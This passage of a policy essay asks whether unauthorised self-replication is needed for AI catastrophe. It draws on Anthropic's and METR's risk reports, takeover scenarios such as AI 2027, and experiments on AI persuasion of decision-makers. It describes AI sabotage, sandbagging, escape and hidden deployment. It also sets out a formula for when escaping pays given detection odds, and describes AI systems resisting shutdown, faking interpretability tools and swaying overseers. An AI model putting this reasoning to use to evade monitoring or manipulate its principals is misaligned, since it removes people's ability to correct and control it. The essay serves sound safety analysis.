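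Hubinger does take exfiltration seriously elsewhere in the essay. He proposes testing safety checks with a war game, in which a misaligned model tries to get itself, or future models like it, past those at MAGMA. An umpire would also declare the model the winner if it exfiltrated itself, or if it leaked secrets that would probably lead to its replication outside. Escape is therefore one of several ways to win, and counts the same as MAGMA deploying the model by mistake.

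### Anthropic's ratings and METR's doubts

Anthropic thinks escape matters less, at least for Claude Opus 4.6. Its February report covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The table's last two columns give Anthropic's ratings, and the second column is based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Pathway | Unauthorised copy needed? | Frequency and difficulty of the misconduct | Monitoring as a safeguard |
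|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | No | Frequent, easy | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important safety experiments | No | Rare, hard | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later models to use | No | Rare, hard | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | No | Moderate, moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Yes | Rare, hard | Moderate |
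| A lasting hidden deployment inside Anthropic | In one of its two forms | Moderate, hard | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | No | Varied | Moderate |
| Influence on decisions in major governments | No | Frequent, moderate | Weak |

Anthropic judged that even a successful escape would be less likely to lead to irreversible harm than most of the other pathways. The model would have to pay for its own computing power and might shut down if it ran out of money or had a technical fault. The company even suggests that it might learn more from catching an attempt than it would lose from a successful one. Anthropic kept self-exfiltration as one of six pathways in its April 2026 report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

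Hidden internal deployment is an awkward case for the critics. In one form, a model starts a lasting instance of itself on Anthropic's own systems, with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. This is arguably self-replication if the instance has its own chips, and the copying is useful because the new instance can do things that a monitored one cannot. In the other form, the model copies nothing and only obtains privileged access to instances that are already running. A ban on unauthorised copying could therefore block the first form, but security that only checks for weights leaving the company would miss both. A model may not need either form if its developer has left a gap in the monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights an instance, from the company's August report, of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

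In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible, and the February report used nearly the same words. In August the company raised its overall rating to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also argues that catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from its own use. The assessment includes a review by Claude, an example of how much Anthropic already trusts its models.

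METR published its own review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

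If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, harm from AI that never leaves its developer could become possible just because the models improve, even if no safeguard gets worse. It would also be hard to tell when that had happened. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the existing tests. Other companies share this problem with Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally.

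### Copies outside as insurance

A supporter of the red line might reply that a misaligned system inside a laboratory would still have reason to copy itself elsewhere, in case its plan failed and the company shut it down.

Whether the insurance is worth the premium depends on the odds. Suppose that the inside plan would succeed with probability *s*. If the system tries to copy itself out, staff notice with probability *d*, and then both the copy and the plan fail. If they do not notice and the plan fails anyway, the outside copy still reaches the same end with probability *r*. The chance of success is *s* without copying and (1 − d)(s + (1 − s)r) with it, so copying pays only if

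d < (1 − s)r / (s + (1 − s)r)

In an example with invented numbers, an outside copy has a 10% chance of success (*r*). If the inside plan has a 50% chance, the system should copy itself only if the risk of detection is below about 9%. That limit rises to about 66% if the inside plan has only a 5% chance.

The right-hand side of the formula is also the probability of necessity, the share of catastrophes involving a copy that would not have happened without the copy. A system with good prospects inside its developer therefore has little reason to copy itself, and if it did, blocking the copy would avert only 9% of those catastrophes. For a system with poor prospects the figure is 66%, so the reply about insurance is right about such systems.

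A system could be losing because staff have become suspicious, or because they are about to retrain it or replace it with a model that does not share its goals. Stix and colleagues expect models to succeed one another rapidly, which would put many of them in this position unless they could influence their successors. Weak monitoring also makes insurance more worthwhile by lowering *d*, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring have some bearing on replication too. And *r* will rise as models get better at supporting themselves. Anthropic's low estimate of the stakes was for a model it thought would struggle to do so, whereas Hubinger was writing about more capable ones.

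A trusted system that nobody suspects would mostly expose itself by trying to escape. In February, Anthropic expected escape attempts by Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than they succeeded, and thought its monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed one. The risk continues after a successful escape, because the outside copy has the same weights as the instances still working in the company, and anyone who catches it misbehaving has evidence against all of them. The formula assumes that the company acts on what it finds. If staff hesitated, or the copy survived its discovery, an escaped copy would become more attractive as insurance.

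A system could also insure against shutdown without copying itself. Hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data could outlast the model that planted them, and Stix and colleagues suggest that a system might try to persuade instances already running at customers to adopt its values. The developer could still get rid of all of these by shutting down its models, cleaning its code and retraining on checked data, but it could not recall a copy on somebody else's machine.

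A copy outside the developer could also matter even if it achieved nothing by itself. Anthropic notes that a model which moved its weights to a poorly protected server would make them easier for criminals to steal, even if its attempt to operate independently failed. The thieves could use the model to help them make a weapon, and the resulting catastrophe would have depended on the escape even though it did not benefit the AI system.

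## Written scenarios: takeover through authorised deployment

Several well-known stories of AI takeover begin with ordinary purchases. An AI system does some job better or more cheaply than people do, so firms, armies and government departments install it, and their rivals have to follow or fall behind. After some years, the staff who used to do the job have left and nobody can check the system's work any more. People still have the legal right to take back control, but they can't switch the system off without also stopping the payments, electricity or supplies that depend on it.

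In such a scenario, every instance runs where its owner put it. The system doesn't need to copy itself to get the main benefit of copying, which is surviving when people want to turn it off. A developer that hosts its own model could still stop every instance at once, but it would hesitate if doing so also shut down hospitals and power grids.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, though, probably fewer than one person in ten uses it.

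### The slow version and the sudden version

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told this story in two forms. He begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In his slow version, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, for example, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions that leave decisions to systems trained on such measures look successful while drifting away from what anybody wanted. The people in them gradually lose the ability to notice the drift, or to win the argument when they do. This failure can happen without the systems turning on anyone, though they may still be quite capable and pursue goals of their own, as a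 LessWrong comment argues in its title, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow version of this takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to run. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and military service has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, the government loses that reason. As people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in others, because economic power shapes both politics and culture. The result could be lasting human disempowerment, and therefore a catastrophe, even if no AI system disobeyed an order. A ban on unauthorised copying would not prevent this, because none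 of these steps requires an AI system to copy itself without permission.

Christiano's sudden version does involve defection. Training can produce systems that try to expand their own influence, for much the same reason that competitive economies and natural ecosystems do. While people can respond, such a system does best by being useful, which also brings it more responsibility. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack puts everything under strain, and a few automated systems stop cooperating. Their failure disrupts others, and the failures spread faster than people can deal with them. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. The systems do not need secret copies, because they already run the institutions that people would use against them.

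In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) bases his argument on the number of AI systems that could be run, assuming roughly human skills and leaving superintelligence aside. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If a population that large set out to disempower humanity, he thinks, people would have a "civilization-level problem". In his illustration of how the systems might win, they recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property where the systems can run beyond their developers' reach. A red line on replication would forbid that step, but the systems start from a huge population that a developer chose to run.

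### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its five authors, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year in their forecast, and they have since moved that forecast later.

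Self-replication comes up early in the plot but never leads to an escape. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. Agent-2 never tries this, and OpenBrain decides to use it for research and not release it. In February spies steal the weights. Using an insider's credentials, they extract about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers, in less than two hours overall. In August, American officials make plans for a rogue AI. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that one might escape and ally itself with a foreign power, and the government and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

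OpenBrain makes the copies, running 200,000 instances of Agent-3 in March, 300,000 of Agent-4 in September and 400,000 of Agent-5 in November. In June, 250,000 instances of Agent-3 use only 6% of the company's computing power.

Agent-4 is the first model to work against the company, and it does so by sabotaging safety research and planning to give its successor goals that serve Agent-4. Staff find signs of this and somebody leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using the model. The story has two endings, and in the one called "race" the committee decides to continue by six votes to four. From there, as *AI 2027* tells it, the takeover advances through a series of permissions:

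- **Late 2027:** OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access, and nearly all of them talk to it for hours a day. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still pull the plug, so it goes on being helpful.
- **2028:** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month.
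- **2029:** The two countries make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it. Under international monitoring, America replaces Agent-5 with the new model on all its chips.
- **2030:** Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live. In the middle of the year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones.

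At no point before the killing does an AI system need a copy on a machine that nobody gave it.

AI 2027 explains why Agent-4 doesn't escape from its data centre. As long as it appears loyal, it will receive more and more responsibility and get to design Agent-5, so it has little reason to leave. A footnote adds that escape is possible but probably not the most likely course, because the drawbacks for the AI, such as people eventually noticing, seem to outweigh the benefits.

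The same footnote gives three reasons why they could be wrong, and each changes a term in the insurance calculation from the discussion of sabotage inside a laboratory. If a successor is hard to align, the inside plan is less likely to work (*s* falls). If a company in a race responds hastily and ineffectively, getting caught sets the AI back less than was assumed in the calculation. If outside copies can move faster because they no longer need human approval, they are more likely to succeed (*r* rises).

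In the "slowdown" ending, a copy of Agent-4 outside OpenBrain's control would have mattered. The committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the memory that half a million instances of Agent-4 share. Researchers then isolate earlier versions of the model and question them separately until their lies contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The shutdown succeeds because every instance runs where OpenBrain can reach it. If Agent-4 had first installed itself somewhere else, the researchers could have uncovered its plan and still failed to stop it.

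### An escape story for comparison

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a story that does depend on escape. A company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable gradually escapes containment and kills everyone. An unsigned review of the book objects that the plot depends on a "parallel scaling technique" that makes the model abruptly more capable. The reviewer finds it at least as plausible that people would gradually hand AI more economic control because it is useful, and suggests this would be harder to stop because it is less dramatic.

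The details of Sable can change without ruining the plot. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* explains that a video version made the AI many separate copies instead of one unified mind, and had it adjust its own weights directly, to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. Removing the escape would damage the plot more, because the escape puts Sable out of Galvanic's reach. But the book's general thesis doesn't depend on the escape. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people lose control by default if they build superhuman AI, and that could happen by other routes.

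| Scenario | Who starts the dangerous instances? | Does the AI copy itself without permission? | Does the plot survive if that step is removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow version | Firms and governments | No | Yes, nothing changes |
| Christiano, sudden version | Firms, governments and armies | Not in any step the plot needs | Yes |
| Karnofsky | The developer, and later human allies who rent servers | In part of his illustration | Probably, but the systems would have to win from machines that people can reach |
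| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, governments and consumers | No | Yes, nothing changes |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain, then the American and Chinese governments | No, although Agent-2 may be able to | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable, after its escape | Yes | Not as written |

### How the *Loss of Control Playbook* sorted the literature

The six scenarios are a small, hand-picked sample. For the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) searched much more widely, reviewing 130 works. To pass their three tests, a scenario had to explain in causal detail how an outcome came about, fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and be concrete enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Forty scenarios passed the first two tests, and twelve passed all three.

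They then sorted outcomes into three grades. *Deviation* covers harm that is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, which they price at about $540 trillion. Of the twelve scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict.

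Only two of the twelve passages that Stix and colleagues quote explicitly describe an AI copying itself, and both are bounded. In one, by Shah and colleagues, an AI hacks into other computers to run illicit copies, which steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people into approving its code. In the other, by Barnett and Gillen, an AI copies itself to data centres around the world for redundancy and then helps terrorist groups to make biological weapons. A third passage, also bounded, is borderline. In it, a security system that people have installed across many sectors locks out its administrators and resists removal because it sits in "firmware and backups". None of the strict passages mentions copying. In seven of the twelve scenarios, firms, utilities or armed forces put the AI where it does the damage.

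This partly supports the critics by showing that people who write concretely about losing control often do so without self-replication. But it doesn't show that replication leads only to the milder outcomes, because the quoted passages are short and a work may discuss copying elsewhere. The grades also depend on rough assumptions about how much harm each scenario would do. Stix and colleagues graded Barnett and Gillen's attack as bounded because they assumed a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. They gave the same grade to another scenario in which they assumed that an engineered virus would kill between 25% and 35% of humanity. Bounded loss of control therefore ranges from a $3 billion theft to more than two billion deaths, and the upper part of that range is a catastrophe.

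The *Playbook* is even less informative about what copying contributes. Its graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. One would expect self-replication to affect persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes, so the graph cannot show whether scenarios with copying are harder to stop than equally costly ones without it.

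They also left out gradual disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Replication has no obvious role in that route, so the omission probably makes replication look more common among the concrete scenarios than it is in the literature as a whole.

Critch and Russell describe a web of automated companies that people eventually have to stop by physical means. The outcome depends on whether people can agree to act in time. In the best case, they organise a shutdown and suffer decades of economic dislocation, which falls under the bounded grade. In the worst case, humanity dies out before it can mount a coordinated defence, which falls under the strict grade.

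Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether self-replication is strictly necessary even for the loss-of-control risks that involve ARA. They advise policymakers to limit where people deploy AI systems, what tools and resources the systems can reach, and what the systems have permission to do. These recommendations mostly don't address capabilities.

### Coherence and frequency

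The example of the terrorist group and its virus already described a coherent catastrophe without self-replication, but a hidden step is harder to overlook in a longer scenario. When a scenario specifies who runs which model, on whose computers and in which month, readers can check whether the plot depends on unauthorised copying. According to *AI 2027*, the research and tabletop exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are in such discussions.

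The same detail makes each story unlikely. A plot with five steps, each 70% likely given the one before, has about a 17% chance of happening in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls giving its guess about the AI's goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says that any individual guess of this kind will be unlikely.

Five of the six scenarios in the table probably work without unauthorised copying, but that does not mean that five in six catastrophes would happen without it. Writers choose plots for many reasons, including to correct a stereotype, as Christiano did. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented among the twelve scenarios from their search because its harm is so easy to quantify.

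*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theoretical arguments, parables and a long piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence. The criticism has some force, but critics of the red line have to accept that it also applies to the story of Agent-4, which is no better evidence that AI systems will stay where they are than the story of Sable is that they will escape.

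The reasoning behind a plot can bear on frequency. The argument that a trusted system has little to gain from escaping applies to many possible futures, not only to the one in *AI 2027*. Its strength depends on the odds in the insurance calculation, which a story cannot supply.

### The reply that AI must be cheap to copy

A defender of the red line can accept all these plots and still object that every one depends on copying. People need about twenty years to grow up and learn a profession, whereas OpenBrain can add a hundred thousand expert researchers in months. If AI systems multiplied as slowly as people do, firms would need decades to replace their staff, AI labour would be too scarce to make human labour worthless, and governments would still depend on their citizens, so none of these scenarios would work. Copying also helps to explain why deployed systems might defect together, because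 instances of one model share whatever flaws and aims training gave it, while no two people turn out alike. Karnofsky's argument rests on the size of the AI population, and an overview on his blog, Cold Takes, describes an AI's ability to copy itself quickly as crucial. On this view, copying is necessary after all, and critics avoid that conclusion only by excluding authorised copies.

The defender is right about how much depends on easy copying, but the argument uses "copying" to mean both copyability, which is a property of software, and unauthorised self-copying, which is something an AI system does. The scenarios require copyability, and a rule against unauthorised self-copying would not change that property. Such a rule would not remove any of OpenBrain's 400,000 instances of Agent-5. In Mackie's terms, copyability is a background condition in all these scenarios, and most of them reach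 the same outcome without unauthorised self-copying.

The ability to copy a model is also most useful to whoever has the chips to run the copies. If each of 300,000 instances needed the same rented hardware as the largest model in Air and colleagues' experiments, running them would cost between $13 billion and $21 billion a year. The cost might be much lower, because one set of chips can often serve several instances, or higher for a larger model. A company can recover this cost from its customers, whereas a self-replicating AI would have to earn or steal the money, or take over the machines, while people were trying to stop it.

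The reply is still partly right. Copyability makes an escape more dangerous, because a single escaped copy can become many if it finds the hardware. It is also a reason to consider rules that the red line does not contain, such as limits on how many instances one operator may run or how much of an industry may depend on a single model.

OpenBrain never crosses a red line that forbids only the act of unauthorised copying. The Beijing statement forbids the *ability*, and under that wording OpenBrain would probably have had to stop in January 2027, when its safety team tested Agent-2. The rule would then have prevented a takeover that involved no unauthorised copying, because it would have stopped OpenBrain from building Agent-2's successors, which were dangerous for other reasons.

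The distinction between authorised and unauthorised copies also weakens if AI systems can influence the people who give permission. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's intentions are harmless. The committee relies on this kind of evidence when it grants Agent-5 more autonomy, so its approval no longer gives people control over Agent-5.

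## Experiments on people: can AI win over those who decide?

In reality, as in *AI 2027*, people make the decisions about AI systems. An executive approves more computing power, a security team grants access to a server, or a board keeps or retires a model. An AI system that can convince these people, its principals, can gain resources, permissions or protection from shutdown without breaking into anything. A single instance can do this, perhaps in one conversation.

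Persuasion can therefore keep an AI running, which is what copying is supposed to contribute to a takeover. It also gets around the Beijing red line, because an AI that persuades an engineer to install it on a second set of machines has both human approval and human assistance. This protection is weaker than an escaped copy's, though, because the person who gave permission can withdraw it. So it matters both how strongly an AI can influence people and how long the effect lasts.

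### The AI-box games

The idea comes from an old argument about whether an advanced AI could be kept safely in a sealed computer that can only exchange text with its operators. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI would talk its way out. In 2002 he tried to show this by playing the AI himself, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Each game was a private online chat of at least two hours with a "gatekeeper", who only had to keep refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second. He won both and then lost two of three later games, according to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*.

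The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats, and a gatekeeper who types the words of release by mistake doesn't lose. Both players must keep the conversation secret. His reason is that sceptics who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper can't tell themselves it would never have worked on them. But secrecy prevents anyone from finding out whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, to tiredness or to a wish to make the danger look real.

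Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The same man played the AI in all five games, and nothing dangerous got out when a gatekeeper gave in. Under the rules, one gatekeeper has sole power over the release and can't consult friends or demand that the AI convince a committee. Companies and governments seldom make decisions this way. Yudkowsky lists a committee of gatekeepers among the variants others might try.

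### Against debating champions and canvassers

Researchers can now test a real AI instead of having a person play one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the effects relative to that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

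| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |

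The debaters could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts the next time but were not measurably more persuasive, and the AI still led by about four points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people rarely noticed the errors. The participants could not check 37 claims, but a principal with staff and a few days can, so this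 advantage is probably smaller where decisions are slow.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In both experiments, the correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced was close to zero, so opinions are a poor guide to actions of this kind. The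 AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

That last result may be more relevant to principals. If an executive already wants to move faster, an AI system that would benefit from more computing power only has to get the executive to act, which seems to be easier than changing the executive's mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the effects had faded when they contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about the charity were offered a new £1, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave. An AI that relies on ongoing permission would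 therefore have to keep persuading people. But fading doesn't protect against a decision that is hard to reverse, such as handing over a password or sending a model's weights to a partner.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A misaligned assistant might persuade its users gradually and covertly instead of arguing openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

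Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models beat ordinary campaign advertisements in survey experiments on 19,145 people. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for such effects in the American midterm elections and found hardly any. In one campaign that used chatbots to send text messages, 1.7% of the voters it contacted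 replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand contacted. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage over professionals probably doesn't carry over to the real world.

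This is reassuring for voters, but less so for people who work with AI. Voters can ignore a text message, but a researcher who uses AI agents all day has asked for the agents' advice and will read it. An economic policy probably comes up only occasionally in eight weeks of ordinary chat, while the question of which experiment to run next comes up every day. Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is that people in experiments volunteer their attention, as do people who supervise AI systems.

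Unlike the participants in the experiments with debaters, principals will also know that they are talking to an AI, but this may not help them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them thought that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Someone who has to decide whether to shut the AI down has better reasons to argue than these participants did.

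### Professionals who check an AI's work

Experts' decisions at work are closer to the case in question than voters' opinions are. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes from data) a task that took about an hour. With Claude's help, the specialists estimated an advisory programme's effect on a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The task involved four technical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip that the specialists did not know about determined which option Claude would favour, and Claude made the best honest case for it.

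They chose the option Claude favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if Claude had no influence. Specialists who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if Claude disagreed with them than if it agreed. Claude also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random, but this had a smaller effect of about 17 points, which could be chance. Yet the coin flips that determined what Claude favoured were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If the four technical decisions account for most of that, Claude influenced the final recommendation mainly through choices that did not appear to decide it.

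Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than Claude's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments and 15% mentioned Claude.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about oversight. The specialists lost little by going along with Claude, because both options were reasonable, and the researchers can't tell whether Claude persuaded them or they didn't care enough to object. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that Claude was also instructed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, so the experiment didn't test a dishonest agent. The same article notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Deferring to Claude was also mostly sensible, since 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws,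 against 6% of those done with it, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news item *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) nonetheless rightly treats the result as a matter of human oversight. When Hubinger's MAGMA tests its model for misalignment, it leaves decisions like the choice of a measure or a statistical method to that model. A model with a hidden preference could argue, without falsifying anything, for whichever defensible test it was more likely to pass.

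Questioning an AI's answer gives people little protection against being persuaded by it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh reports on 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4, now an old model, to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its answer, it produced more figures in support, and when they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and kept to its conclusion. The researchers logged these exchanges but had no comparison group, so the study is better evidence about the model's replies than about how often the consultants gave in. They advise people to check an AI's claims outside the conversation.

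### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and that some of them had come to treat the model as a confidant or romantic partner. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying customers got the model back.

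GPT-4o lasted another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Programmers could still reach it through OpenAI's paid interface, according to the company's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The nearest thing to copying came from users, some of whom had started to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

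Users' attachment to GPT-4o does not show that it manipulated them to escape shutdown. It had a people-pleasing style, and people complain when a product they like is withdrawn. Coca-Cola drinkers got the old recipe back in 1985 by protesting. Some GPT-4o users also had practical reasons to object, since OpenAI says that some customers needed more time to move creative work to another model. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Showing that GPT-4o manipulated its users would require evidence that it deceived them in order to stay in service, for instance by telling them falsehoods about its successor or by cultivating users who had influence at OpenAI.

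The case shows that customers' affection for a model can delay its retirement, at least when the company has only commercial reasons for retiring it. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with something newer and lost little by waiting. If it had believed the model was dangerous, a day of complaints would probably have mattered much less.

### From one person to a committee

Important decisions about AI usually involve several people. Whether a group is harder to persuade than one person depends on whom the AI can talk to and how the group votes. For example, suppose each member of a five-person committee independently has a 30% chance of approving an AI system's request, and a conversation with the AI raises this by 21 points, to 51%. The 21-point increase comes from the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the rest of the example is invented.

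| Members the AI talks to | Chance that at least three of five approve | Chance that all five approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.2% |
| One | 22% | 0.4% |
| All five | 52% | 3.5% |

If the AI can reach only one member, the committee works as a safeguard. If it can talk to everyone, it raises the chance of approval by 36 points under majority voting, compared with 21 points for a single decision-maker. Requiring all five members to agree keeps the chance low in every row. Majority voting also protects better when members start out firmly opposed. If the AI raises each member's chance of approving from 5% to 26%, the majority approves only 11% of the time. A divided committee is more vulnerable, and in *AI 2027* only two votes out of ten separate the two endings.

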